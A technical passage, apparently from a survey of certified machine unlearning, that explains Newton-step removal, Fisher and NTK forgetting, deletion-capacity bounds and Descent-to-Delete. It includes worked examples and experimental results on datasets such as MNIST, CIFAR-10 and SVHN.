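A provider who can wait may collect m requests and handle them with a single Newton step. Δ is then the sum of m contributions, so it can be m times as long, and so can the step. The Hessian can change m times as much along the longer step, and the leftover gradient is the product of the change and the step. The worst-case bound therefore grows as m²:

‖leftover gradient‖ ≤ 4γm²C² / (λ²(n − m))

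In the example, the bound is about 100 for ten deletions in one batch and about 10 in total for ten separate deletions. Separate deletions are more accurate because the provider recomputes the Hessian after every step, but the provider must then invert it ten times. Splitting a batch into k equal parts divides the bound by about k.

The m² growth overestimates the error for ordinary requests. The gradients cancel at the minimum, so those of a random group of records partly offset each other. The length of their sum grows roughly as √m, and its square as m. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that, in their Gaussian setting, the error of the Newton step grows about linearly with the number of records for random groups. Growth as m² occurs only for the worst possible group, such as many similar records that all pull the weights the same way. A certificate must cover that group too, unless the provider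 computes the bound for the actual batch. When Guo and colleagues removed records in batches of ten, the running total of the computed bounds grew roughly linearly.

### The experiments

Guo and colleagues first tested the method on distinguishing 3s from 8s in MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The classifier worked directly on the 784 pixels, and δ was 10⁻⁴. Raising λ or σ allowed more deletions before retraining but lowered accuracy. A larger λ shortens every Newton step, but a very large one makes the penalty dominate the loss. The worst-case bounds on the leftover gradient were several orders of magnitude above the computed bounds, which were themselves far above the true value, so much of the noise was unnecessary for hiding the actual error.

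For harder tasks they trained a linear classifier on the outputs of a neural network. If the network has learned only from public data that nobody will ask to delete, the certificate needs to cover only the linear classifier. On LSUN, a set of scene photographs in ten categories, they used a million images and a network trained on Instagram photographs. At ε = 1, the classifier could support over 10,000 deletions, about 1% of its data, before retraining. Its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary classifier on the same features, so its error rate was nearly 50% higher. Because the random term is added during training, the provider loses these 5.3 percentage points even if nobody asks for a deletion.

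The third task was to tell positive from negative film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), with features from RoBERTa, a public language model. The ordinary classifier reached 89.0%, and again a small loss in accuracy allowed many deletions. Deletion was much faster than retraining in every setting:

| Task | One deletion | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
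| LSUN | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| SST | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

The ratios run from about 260 on LSUN to 20,000 on SVHN. How much they matter depends on how quickly the provider must act. Retraining after each of 10,000 separate requests on LSUN would take two weeks, while 10,000 Newton steps would take 80 minutes. But a provider who is allowed to collect requests for a day could retrain once in about two minutes, delete everything exactly and keep the full accuracy. The method is most useful when retraining is slow. In these experiments, retraining was slow only on SVHN, where it includes a neural network.

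For SVHN, a dataset of photographs of house numbers, Guo and colleagues trained the feature network itself on the private data with differential privacy, then put a linear classifier with their random term on top. The ε values of the network and the classifier add up. With ε near 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, while a network with differential privacy in every layer reached 22.7%, little better than always answering with the most common digit. The last layer needed much less noise than full differential privacy would require, and it could partly compensate for the noisy features below it.

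The two models in that comparison offer different protection, since the combination gives its full guarantee only to people who ask for deletion. The network below the classifier also never changes, so its guarantee for several deletions relies on group privacy. If the network's ε is 0.1 for one record, it is 1 for ten. The network, rather than the Newton step, can then limit how many records the provider may delete before the 1.5-hour retraining.

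Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2021), in *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models*, tested the method independently on six datasets. They set σ directly, from 0.01 to 100, rather than deriving it from a chosen ε and δ. Accuracy stayed close to that of a noiseless model until σ reached about 10. At σ = 100 on the ten MNIST digits, their error measure, which divides the gap between two accuracies by their sum, rose to about 19%, equivalent to a fall in accuracy from 90% to about 61%. When they added noise of the same σ directly to the weights, the error was 79%, equivalent to a fall from 90% to about 11%, which is close to random guessing. The same σ does not give the same guarantee in the two cases, so the comparison shows only that adding a random linear term to the loss lowers accuracy less than adding noise of the same σ to the weights.

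The speed advantage depended strongly on the number of features. Forming the Hessian takes about nd² operations and inverting it about d³. Deleting a whole batch in one step was nearly 200 times as fast as retraining on a dataset with 54 features and 50 times as fast on one with 28. It was only 5 times as fast with 3,072 features and 1.8 times as fast with 2,000. Splitting the batch into eight parts makes the update more accurate, but it reduced these last two ratios to 1.03 and 0.35, so retraining would have been almost three times as fast on the dataset with 2,000 features.

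### Why outliers cost more

The error bound for a deletion depends on the square of the step's length, and removing some records moves the weights much further than removing others. When Guo and colleagues ranked the MNIST images by the length of H⁻¹Δ, oddly shaped 3s and 8s had the longest steps and typical ones had the shortest.

Koh and Liang give two reasons for such differences. In logistic regression, the gradient of a record's loss is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. A record that the model gets wrong with 90% confidence has a gradient nine times as long as one it gets right with 90% confidence, if their input vectors are equally long. The bound on the deletion is then 81 times as large. The second reason is the inverse Hessian, which reflects how sharply the loss on the other records rises when the weights change. If a record's gradient points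 in a direction in which the rest of the data varies little, that loss rises slowly and the step is long.

People with unusual data are therefore the hardest to forget, and they may also be the most vulnerable to membership inference. The worst-case bound treats all records the same, but only by assuming that each is the worst outlier. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) shows how an attacker can exploit the differences between records by planting ones whose deletion triggers retraining, so the savings in computation are not guaranteed.

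### The limits that the authors name

Guo and colleagues list four open problems, one of which is inverting the Hessian. This is a d × d matrix, where d is the number of weights, so inverting it is easy for 784 weights but infeasible for a large network. They suggest approximating it with a nearly diagonal matrix.

Another is the gap between the computed bound and the true leftover gradient. Closing it would allow less noise for the same certificate. Later work moves towards this: Rubinstein and Hopkins require strong convexity only in a neighbourhood of the updated weights, and Heinzler and colleagues replace λ with the actual curvature of the retain set. However, better analysis can't always make a single step sufficient. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) concludes that in high dimensions, even one deletion with a single Newton step requires enough noise to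 destroy information the model should keep, and that a second step sharply reduces this noise.

They also suggest that some applications may need only a less demanding definition of removal. The current definition protects against an attacker who sees every weight and knows the whole retain set, so the provider has to add noise to guard against that attacker even if users see only the model's answers.

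The fourth problem is that the method does not support non-convex losses, which rules out deep networks. The argument relies on the penalty to limit the length of the step and to ensure that the loss has a single minimum, so that a model with zero gradient is the retrained model. In a deep network the curvature can be negative, so H⁻¹Δ may lead uphill. Even if the leftover gradient were exactly zero, the weights might be at a different flat point from the one retraining would have found. Guo and colleagues suggest that a proof might examine the loss surface locally and show that deleting a record doesn't move the model out of its current minimum.

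## 2019 to 2020: Gaussian noise shaped by curvature for deep networks

Guo and colleagues' proof requires a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues also use Gaussian noise, but they choose its size in each direction of weight space by weighing how much it raises the loss against how much information it hides. For a quadratic loss, the best choice has a simple formula that puts more noise in directions where the loss curves less. Applying the formula to a real network takes several approximations, and the resulting bound on the remaining information is too large to certify anything.

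### The forgetting Lagrangian

Golatkar and colleagues measure the remaining information by the KL divergence between the unlearned model and the reference. Enough noise can make this as small as the provider likes, but it also ruins the model. They therefore minimise a sum of two terms, which they call the forgetting Lagrangian:

average loss on the retain set after unlearning + λ · KL(unlearned ‖ reference)

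Here λ is the extra loss the provider will accept to remove one nat of information. It is unrelated to the penalty λ of the previous section.

The first term is easy to estimate. The second compares two distributions over all the weights of a network, which nobody can write down because they depend on every random choice made in training. Golatkar and colleagues instead compare models one seed at a time, where a seed is the number that fixes those random choices. For each seed, they take one model trained on all the data and another trained on the retain set, and add the same kind of noise to both. The divergence between these two noisy models, averaged over seeds, is at least as large as the true divergence, because mixing the outcomes of many seeds can only make the two distributions harder to tell apart.

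With the seed fixed, each model is a single point before noise is added. If the two points are a distance g apart in some direction, and the noise has variance v in that direction, the divergence is g²/(2v). In the earlier example, the gap was 0.01 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.048, so the divergence is about 0.02 nats. The provider can reduce the divergence by updating the weights to shrink g, by raising v, or both.

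### Why flat directions get more noise

Take one direction in which the loss on the retain set has curvature b. Noise of variance v raises that loss by ½bv on average. The provider does not know the gap that the update has left, so the derivation treats it as random, with mean zero and variance s². The total cost in this direction is

½·b·v + λ·s²/(2v)

More noise raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest at v = s·√(λ/b).

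With many weights, the variances become a covariance matrix Σ, which also records how the noise in one weight goes together with the noise in another. If B is the Hessian on the retain set and Σ_h is the covariance of the gap, the cost is

½·tr(BΣ) + (λ/2)·tr(Σ_hΣ⁻¹)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Setting the derivative with respect to Σ to zero gives ΣBΣ = λΣ_h. If the gap is equally likely to point in any direction, so that Σ_h = s²I, the solution is

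Σ = s·√λ · B^(−1/2)

The variance of the noise is then inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature, and its standard deviation to the fourth root.

Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures 100 and 0.01, and a typical gap of s = 0.01 in each. To bring the divergence down to 0.02 nats, isotropic noise needs a standard deviation of about 0.071 in both directions, which raises the loss by 0.250. The formula gives standard deviations of 0.050 in the steep direction and 0.50 in the flat one. The divergence is the same, but the loss rises by 0.127, so the increase from isotropic noise is about 1.96 times as large.

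In general, for d directions, the ratio of the two loss increases is

d · tr(B) / (tr B^(1/2))²

The ratio is 1 when all the curvatures are equal and never exceeds d, so with two directions the reduction is at most a factor of 2. The reduction can be much larger when a few directions are steep and the rest are nearly flat. For a model with a million weights, if 1,000 directions have curvature 1 and the rest have curvature 10⁻⁶, the ratio is about 250.

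This saving depends on averaging over the direction of the gap, which an (ε, δ) certificate does not allow. If the gap of 0.01 lies entirely along the steep direction, the shaped noise leaves 0.020 nats and the isotropic noise only 0.010. Doubling the variance of the shaped noise would fix this, but its loss increase would then be about 0.25, the same as for isotropic noise. If only the gap's length is known, isotropic noise is therefore the best choice for the worst case. Shaped noise helps a certificate only if the gap is known to be smaller in steep directions. Guo and colleagues' random term uses this because they bound a leftover gradient, and a gradient of a given size corresponds to a smaller gap in steeper directions.

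### From the formula to a real network

The formula covers the gap that remains after an update, but for a quadratic loss Golatkar and colleagues also derive an update that leaves no gap. They assume training follows gradient flow, meaning that the weights move down the gradient of the loss continuously instead of in discrete steps. The update then has a closed form, which is equivalent to running training backwards from the final weights to the starting point and forwards again on the retain set.

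The average salary example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose training starts at 0 and stops at time 1, before it has converged. The weight has moved 63% of the way to 505, reaching 319.2. Training without Rick for the same time would have reached 316.1, so the correct update is −3.1. A Newton step would move the weight to 500. In a test on logistic regression with early stopping, where the forget set was one of two clusters in a class, the time-dependent update made the unlearned and retrained distributions overlap almost perfectly over 100 seeds, with less than 1 nat of information remaining.

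Deep networks violate all the assumptions behind this result. Their loss is not quadratic, and the quadratic approximation is worst far from the current weights, where large noise in flat directions moves the model. Golatkar and colleagues found that the loss was convex and almost flat along the straight line from the original model to the retrained one. This supports the approximation along that line, but the noise moves the weights in every direction.

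Real training also takes discrete steps on random batches of data, so gradient flow predicts its end point only roughly. The variance s² is meant to cover this error, but nobody measures the error. Users instead tune λ and s² together as one number, so the noise is no longer derived from a known error.

Computing the Hessian of a deep network takes too much computation, and some of its curvatures may be negative, in which case B^(−1/2) does not exist. Golatkar and colleagues replace it with the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of the gradients of the model's log-probabilities, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. For logistic regression the two matrices are equal. For example, if the input is 1 and the model gives one label a probability of 0.9, the gradient has size 0.1 for that label and 0.9 for the other. The average square is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81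 = 0.09, which is also the curvature of the logistic loss there. The Fisher matrix is never negative in any direction, so in a deep network it misses any downward curvature.

The full Fisher matrix is too large to store, so the method keeps only its diagonal. This loses the flat directions that involve several weights at once. For example, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves the loss 50·(w₁ + w₂)² unchanged, so noise in that direction could be large without affecting the loss. But the diagonal entry is 100 for each weight, so the formula gives both weights small, independent noise.

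The last simplification, dropping the Newton step, has the most serious drawback. The diagonal approximation turned out to be too crude for that step, so the version for deep networks, called Fisher forgetting, only adds noise. The noise then has to mask the whole difference between the original and the retrained model. To keep that difference small, Golatkar and colleagues start both models from the same pretrained network and train them briefly, so the method cannot remove anything from the pretraining data. For linear models, where the full matrix is feasible to compute, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis describe a version that keeps the Newton step and then adds Fisher-shaped noise.

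A second variant, variational forgetting, finds the noise by optimisation instead of computing a Fisher matrix. It looks for the largest noise that raises the loss least, by minimising

average loss on the retain set with noise − λ · log|Σ|

where the determinant |Σ| measures the volume over which the noise spreads. For a quadratic loss the solution is Σ = 2λB⁻¹, so the variance is inversely proportional to the curvature itself and not to its square root. Golatkar and colleagues report in their appendix that the same power also worked better for Fisher forgetting.

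If the gap is isotropic, as the derivation of B^(−1/2) assumed, noise with covariance B⁻¹ raises the loss exactly as much as isotropic noise with the same divergence, so shaping the noise has no advantage. B⁻¹ is the best choice if the variance of the gap is inversely proportional to the curvature. That is plausible, because training constrains the weights least where the loss is flat, but the paper does not test it.

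### What the noise did to accuracy

The main experiments used a small convolutional network for images. Golatkar and colleagues pretrained it on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which has ten. They then removed 100 images of one class:

| Model | Test error | Error on forgotten images | Error on retained images | Bound on remaining information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
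| Original | 14.4% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Retrained | 14.6% | 19.3% | 0% | – |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 13.5% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Fisher forgetting | 19.8% | 23.3% | 8.0% | 33,400 nats |
| Variational forgetting | 20.9% | 6.3% | 8.8% | 21,600 nats |

The target is the retrained model's row. That model still classifies about four in five of the forgotten images correctly because it learned the class from other pictures. Fisher forgetting comes close to this on the forgotten images, but its test error is about a third higher than the retrained model's, and it misclassifies one in twelve of the retained images, all of which the original model classified correctly. The damage was smaller on a set of celebrity faces, with a test error of 14.5% against 10.3% for retraining.

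When removing a whole class, both methods reached the ideal 100% error on it. This is weak evidence that the noise works, because *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) points out that the official code also deletes the network's output for that class. That deletion alone produces 100% error.

The bound of 33,400 nats is the closest these results come to a certificate. Whether a given image was in the training data is at most 0.69 nats of information, but the bound allows 334 nats for each of the 100 images. Identifying the 100 deleted images among the 5,000 training images of their class would take only about 490 nats. If the noise has the same covariance around both models, a divergence of 33,400 nats corresponds to two bell curves 258 standard deviations apart, which an attacker could tell apart every time. The separation was 0.21 in the earlier example with ε = 1, and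 reaching that level by adding noise alone would require over a million times the variance.

This is only an upper bound, so the true leakage may be far smaller, but a provider can guarantee only that leakage does not exceed the bound. Computing the bound also requires the retrained model, because the formula includes the distance to that model, and a provider who already has the retrained model could release it instead. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) therefore classes Fisher forgetting as an imperfect approach without guarantees.

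Golatkar and colleagues therefore also relied on attacks. In the most informative one, they trained each unlearned model on the full dataset again and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until its loss fell below a threshold. Relearning should be quick if traces of the forget set remain in the weights. It was quick for all the simpler methods they compared, including training on the forgotten images with random labels and training to increase the loss on those images. Both had looked successful on a forgotten class when judged by error alone. The noisy models took longer, close to the time a retrained model needs. However, part of the delay could come from general damage, since a model that has lost 8% of its retained images also has to relearn those.

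Random labels also made the forgotten images easier to spot, because the model became almost maximally uncertain about them, unlike a model that had never seen them.

Fisher forgetting is also slow, because computing the Fisher matrix makes poor use of graphics processors. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* measured its running time on CIFAR-10 at 0.9 times that of retraining, compared with 0.06 times for fine-tuning. In the same benchmark, its accuracy on retained and test data was among the closest to retraining when a whole class was removed, so the loss of accuracy depends on the task and on how much noise the user chooses. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) adapts the noise to large language models, again scaling it by the fourth root of an approximate curvature.

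### Rare cases in the retained data

The Hessian averages the curvature over all retained records, so a direction can be flat on average but very steep for one record. Suppose 10,000 images remain and only one depends on a certain direction, with a curvature of 100. The average curvature is then 0.01, the same as in the flat direction of the earlier example, where the formula set the standard deviation of the noise to 0.50. Noise of that size raises the average loss by only about 0.001, but it raises the loss on that one image by 12.6.

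Su, Liu and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Why patient data cannot be easily forgotten?*, found this problem in heart scans from 100 patients, who either had one of four diseases or were healthy. They trained a model on 90 patients, then retrained it 90 times, leaving out a different patient each time. The error on the missing patient's images ranged from 0% to 100%, and it exceeded 50% for over 60% of patients. The model can classify these patients only by memorising their details, because they resemble nobody else in the data. When the left-out data was a random group of 100 CIFAR-10 images from one class, the error on those images stayed between 10% and 25%.

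Removing one of these unusual patients with Fisher noise left the model little better than guessing. The retrained model had a test error of 23.7%. Adding enough noise to make the model fail on all the patient's images, as the retrained model does, raised the test error to 74.6%, where guessing among five classes gives 80%. At a low noise level, the model still recognised 85% of the patient's images, but the test error was already 67.1%. Su and colleagues attribute this to the noise falling on all the weights that serve rare patients, including those whose data should stay. They tabulated errors only for the deleted patient and the test set, so they did not directly measure any damage to rare retained patients.

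Their alternative computes the Fisher matrix on the forget set and adds noise only to the 1% of weights that matter most to the deleted patient. The test error then rose to 31.6%, which is much better. However, the method has no bound on the information about the patient that remains, and it works less well for typical patients. The results for one typical patient show that adding noise can be the wrong goal. A model retrained without this patient still classified 99% of the patient's images correctly, so the original model, with an error of 0% on those images, was already close to the target. The lowest level of Fisher noise raised the error on the patient's images to 17.6% and the test error to 40.2%, both far from the retrained model's errors.

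Research on memorisation supports the explanation. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) describes earlier work on language models in which the steepest directions of the Fisher matrix carried structure resembling reasoning, while flatter ones carried memorised samples. It also cites evidence that memorising unusual examples can improve performance on rare groups. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) finds that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably spread across many weights. Noise in flat directions therefore removes memorised details whether or not they belong to the forget set.

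### Linearising around the pretrained weights

Fisher forgetting needs so much noise because it never moves the model towards the retrained one. Its successor, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020), restores that move using a formula other than the Newton step, which fails when a network has more weights than data.

A model with two weights shows the problem. Its output for an input x is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, and training starts at (0, 0). Record A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2, and record B has the input (1, 0) and the target 3. Training on both gives the weights (3, −1), which fit both records exactly. After B is deleted, these weights still fit A, so the gradient on the retain set is zero. The Hessian has no inverse, because the loss on A alone is flat along one line. A Newton step therefore can't find the correct update. Gradient descent from (0, 0) on A alone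 would end at (1, 1), because A's gradient always changes both weights equally. The correct update is therefore (−2, +2), which lies along the flat line.

The curvature cannot reveal where on that line retraining would stop, because this depends on where training began. Golatkar and colleagues therefore approximate the network's outputs by a linear function of the weights around the pretrained values w₀:

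f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀)·(w − w₀)

This is reasonable if fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. With a squared-error loss, the final weights from training with and without the forget set then have exact formulas, and the update is the difference between them. The formulas use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix of the dot products of the output gradients for every pair of training examples. In effect, the update removes from the forgotten examples' gradients whatever part the retained examples share, and moves the weights along the rest. In the two-weight model, this gives exactly the line that A leaves free. Noise with covariance proportional to the inverse Fisher matrix then masks the approximation's errors.

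For real networks, the linear model predicted the direction of the update well but underestimated its length, so Golatkar and colleagues rescaled it using an unproven geometric construction. They also changed the usual weight penalty to pull the weights towards their pretrained values instead of zero, which keeps them in the region where the linear approximation holds.

They tested the method on sets of 500 images, 100 from each of five classes, and removed 25. The error rates, relearning time and success of a membership attack were close to those of retrained models on two architectures and three datasets. Fisher forgetting had much higher errors on retained and test images for the same level of forgetting. The sets were small because the method needs a matrix with a row and a column for every combination of retained image and class. That matrix has about 5.6 million entries for 475 images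 and five classes. It would have 250 billion, taking up about a terabyte, for the 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-10.

A later test was less favourable. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, trained one of those two architectures, ResNet-18, on 1,000 images from five classes of CIFAR-10 and removed half of one class:

| Model | Accuracy on retained images | Test accuracy | Forgotten images on which a membership attack failed |
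|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Retrained | 100.0% | 94.8% | 27.0% |
| Fisher forgetting | 92.7% | 88.8% | 47.3% |
| NTK method | 99.9% | 95.4% | 16.0% |

On the membership attack, Fisher forgetting moved the model's score past the retrained model's, and it lost 6 points of test accuracy. The NTK method kept the full accuracy but moved the score only about halfway from the original model's to the retrained model's. It also recognised slightly altered copies of the forgotten images more often than a retrained model did, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to the terms that a linear approximation leaves out. However, they trained all the models from scratch, and both methods were designed for networks that start from pretrained weights.

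### Attackers who see only the outputs

*Forgetting Outside the Box* also gives a bound for attackers who can query the model but cannot read its weights. The outputs often contain much less information about the forget set than the weights do, because the weights can change along flat directions without changing the outputs.

In the two-weight model, suppose the provider makes no update and adds noise of variance v to each weight of both the original model, (3, −1), and the retrained one, (1, 1). The squared distance between the two sets of weights is 8, so the divergence for an attacker who reads the weights is 4/v. For a single query, the divergence is the squared difference between the two models' outputs before noise, divided by twice the variance of the output noise. Both models output 2 on A's input before noise, so the attacker learns nothing from that query. On B's input they output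 3 and 1, and the divergence is 2/v. On the input (1, −1) they output 4 and 0 with an output variance of 2v, so the divergence is 4/v and the attacker learns as much from this one query as from reading both weights.

For deep networks, the bound for a single query was orders of magnitude lower than the bound for the weights at the same accuracy. As in the example, queries about the forgotten images revealed more than queries about other images. Golatkar and colleagues warn that an attacker could also design queries on which the noise hardly affects the output. The bound grows with the number of queries, and they leave open whether unlimited queries always reveal as much as the weights. A provider relying on this bound would therefore have to limit the number of queries and could never publish the model.

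### Training a network that is already linear

In *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the linear approximation in the NTK method does not remove all the information. They therefore train a linearised network from the start. The provider first trains one set of weights normally on core data that nobody will ask to delete, such as a public image collection. It then freezes these weights, linearises the network around them, and trains a second set, the user weights, on the remaining data with a squared-error loss and a penalty. The loss is exactly quadratic in the user weights and strongly convex, so a Newton step reproduces the retrained minimum.

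The Hessian H is still too large to store, but ordinary training methods can find the Newton step v without forming H, by minimizing ½vᵀHv − gᵀv, where g is the gradient on the retain set. The result is approximate, so the provider adds isotropic noise to cover the error. Unlike the errors of the approximations above, this error shrinks with more computation.

Golatkar and colleagues applied this to ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ImageNet as the core data. They removed 10% of the user data in ten requests. Each request took two or three passes over the data instead of the 50 needed for retraining, a speed-up of 16 to 25 times. The linearised network was about as accurate as a conventionally fine-tuned one. It also matched retrained models on every attack they tried, including relearning time, on which Fisher noise had not matched them. A stronger penalty made forgetting easier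 but lowered accuracy, as it did for Guo and colleagues' linear classifiers. The method removes only user data, so deleting anything from the core data would still require retraining the whole network.

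## 2021 to 2023: how many deletions a model can absorb

The methods described so far try to match the retrained model, which can itself be poor if the people whose data matter most to its accuracy ask for deletion. Sekhari and colleagues therefore asked how many records a provider can unlearn before the loss on new data rises above a set limit, and called this number the deletion capacity. For certified methods, it depends on the number of weights, since every weight receives noise, and on what the provider has stored.

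### From training loss to loss on new data

Guo and colleagues' bounds concern the loss on the retain set, which can remain low while the loss on new data rises. A coin-flipping example, adapted from Sekhari and colleagues, shows this. A model predicts the result z of a fair coin, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, with a single number w, and its loss is (w − z)². The best value for new flips is 0.5, and training on 1,000 flips with exactly 500 heads finds it. A provider who stores the average can delete any of these flips exactly, without noise, and always has the model with the lowest loss on the retain set. But if 300 people who threw heads ask for deletion, w falls to 200/700, or about 0.29, and the expected loss on new flips rises by 0.046.

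The deletion capacity is the largest m for which the expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 (an arbitrary threshold) of the best possible, even for the worst forget set of up to m records. In this example the capacity is 166, because deleting 166 heads moves w to about 0.40. If the requests were random, the provider could delete 975 of the 1,000 flips before the expected loss rose by 0.01.

Every method, including retraining, has the same problem. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some losses and data, the capacity at ε = 1 is at most a fixed fraction of the dataset, even for an algorithm that can use the whole retain set. Unlike that limit, the capacities they could prove for certified algorithms depend on the number of weights.

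### One Newton step, then noise

Their algorithm trains without noise and stores the Hessian of the training loss. When a batch of m requests arrives, it subtracts the deleted records' contributions from the stored Hessian, takes the same Newton step that Guo and colleagues use, and adds isotropic Gaussian noise to the weights. This requires the deleted records but not the retained ones.

The noise has to hide the residual. In the form that Heinzler and colleagues give, the bound is

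residual ≤ m²L²M / (2n²λ³)

and the standard deviation of the noise is this bound times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, as in the Gaussian mechanism. Here n is the number of retained records, and L is the greatest length that the gradient of one record's loss can have. M limits how fast the Hessian changes, so that moving the weights by a distance s changes it by at most M·s. The loss curves upward by at least λ in every direction. Sekhari and colleagues' own bound is four times as large, because their proof allows twice the distance between the original and retrained models.

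The cube of λ comes from two steps. At the original weights, the gradient on the retain set has length at most mL/n, so by strong convexity the retrained model is at most mL/(nλ) away. The Newton step treats the Hessian as constant over that distance, which causes a gradient error of at most ½M times the distance squared, and so a factor of λ² in the denominator. Converting this error back into a distance divides it by λ again. Guo and colleagues needed only λ² because they added their random term to the loss, where it masks the gradient error directly.

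Halving λ therefore multiplies the noise by eight. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the provider has to add a penalty to supply λ, and a large penalty pulls the weights away from their best values. Sekhari and colleagues choose λ to balance the two effects. Without deletions, their best λ is proportional to 1/√n. Preparing for m deletions requires a λ at least √m times as large, or ten times for 100 deletions. The provider has to estimate m before training, and the stronger penalty reduces accuracy even if nobody asks for deletion.

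### Why the number of weights matters

With d weights, the noise vector has a length of about σ√d. If the provider makes no update, as with differential privacy, the noise has to cover a gap proportional to m/n. Its length is then proportional to √d·m/n, and keeping the loss below a fixed limit allows m to grow only as n/√d. After a Newton step the gap is proportional to (m/n)², so the length is proportional to √d·(m/n)² and m can grow as n/d^(1/4). With the other quantities included, Sekhari and colleagues' bounds are

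differential privacy: m ≥ c · nε / √(d ln(e^ε/δ)), up to logarithmic factors

Newton step: m ≥ c′ · n√ε / (d ln(1/δ))^(1/4)

The constants c and c′ depend on the loss. Sekhari and colleagues also cite a proof that the factor √d is unavoidable for algorithms that ignore which records people want to delete. For some losses, such algorithms can't unlearn even one record unless n exceeds a multiple of √d/ε. Unlearning is therefore provably easier than differential privacy. They left open whether the capacity has to fall as d grows.

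With n = 1,000,000 records and d = 10,000 weights, the bounds give 10,000 deletions for differential privacy and 100,000 for the Newton step if all other factors are ignored. Including the constants reduces these numbers drastically. With L = 1, M = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, which are plausible for logistic regression, and ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound on the loss guarantees only 17 deletions for the Newton step and none for adding noise to the trained weights in advance. The true capacities may be much higher, since each step of the proof assumes the worst case, but a provider can promise only what the bound guarantees.

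Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, settled how much unlearning differential privacy provides. If α is the permitted increase in loss, the capacity is, up to constant factors,

convex loss: nεα / √(d ln(1/δ))

strongly convex loss: nε√α / √(d ln(1/δ))

For α = 0.01, √α is 0.1, so the second expression is ten times the first. When δ = 0, d replaces √d, though the upper and lower bounds then differ by a factor of α.

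The proof that no such algorithm can do better starts with one that stays private when m records change at once, and runs it on a dataset in which every record appears m times. Changing one original record changes m copies, so the algorithm is differentially private in the ordinary sense for n/m records, and known limits on private averaging apply. The theorem is worded to cover every unlearning algorithm that stores nothing besides the model, but the proof covers only those that ignore the forget set, because an algorithm that uses the forget set need not be differentially private.

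Huang and Canonne argue that an organisation that already uses differential privacy for other reasons can handle this many deletions without extra work. They do not recommend differential privacy as a method of unlearning.

### Gradient steps instead of a Newton step

A provider with access to the retain set can also approach the retrained model by ordinary training. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2021), in *Descent-to-Delete*, start from the current weights, take a number of gradient steps on the retain set, and then add Gaussian noise. Under strong convexity, each step shrinks the distance to the retrained model by at least a fixed factor γ < 1. After I steps,

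distance ≤ γ^I · mL/(nλ)

The noise is proportional to this distance, so it falls exponentially with the number of steps. With the best step size, γ = (β − λ)/(β + λ), where β is the largest curvature. In a round bowl, β equals λ and one step is enough. In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1, γ is 0.98, and reducing the noise tenfold takes about 115 steps.

With L = 1, M = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 as before, β = 0.26 and n = 10,000, one deletion moves the minimum by at most 0.01. Hiding a gap of that size took noise of about 0.048 per weight in the earlier example. One Newton step lowers the bound to 0.0005, so the noise can be twenty times smaller. Gradient descent takes 39 steps to reach the same bound and 51 to reach 0.0002.

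With 784 weights, 39 passes over the retain set take about 300 million operations, and inverting the Hessian takes about 480 million. With 10,000 weights, the passes take about 4 billion and the inversion about 1 trillion, so gradient steps need far less computation than inversion for larger models.

They also work better with large batches of deletions and weak penalties. The Newton bound grows as m², while the gap that the update is supposed to shrink grows only as m. In this example the two are equal at 20 deletions, and beyond that the provider could certify the deletions with less noise by making no update at all. With λ = 0.001, the Newton bound for a single deletion is 0.5, five times the original gap of 0.1. Gradient descent still reaches 0.0005, though it needs about 665 steps.

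Neel and colleagues were the first to handle arbitrarily long sequences of requests without increasing the error or the work per deletion. They do this by shrinking the gap after each deletion. If each deletion adds at most 0.01 and 39 steps then divide the total by 20, the gap left after those steps never exceeds about 0.00053, however many requests arrive. In Guo and colleagues' method, by contrast, leftover gradients add up until the provider has to retrain.

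This calculation assumes that the provider privately keeps the noiseless weights and continues from them. Neel and colleagues distinguish between guarantees that cover only the published model and stronger ones that also cover everything the algorithm stores. Storing noiseless weights would violate the stronger guarantee, but a provider who continued from the noisy weights would also have to shrink the old noise. The algorithms Neel and colleagues give for the weaker guarantee are therefore more efficient.

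Heinzler and colleagues later recalibrated both Descent-to-Delete and the Newton algorithm to need less noise.

### Requests that depend on earlier releases

People may ask for deletion because of what a published model reveals about them. If researchers publish an attack that identifies some of the people in the training data, those people are more likely to request deletion. Their requests then depend on the model, and therefore on the random choices made in training it. Many proofs assume that requests are independent of those choices.

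*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly a guarantee can fail without that assumption. Its example uses SISA with three random shards, on data in which every record appears twice. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the right label for records in that shard and a dummy answer for all others. The majority vote is right only if the two copies are in different shards, which happens for about two thirds of the pairs.

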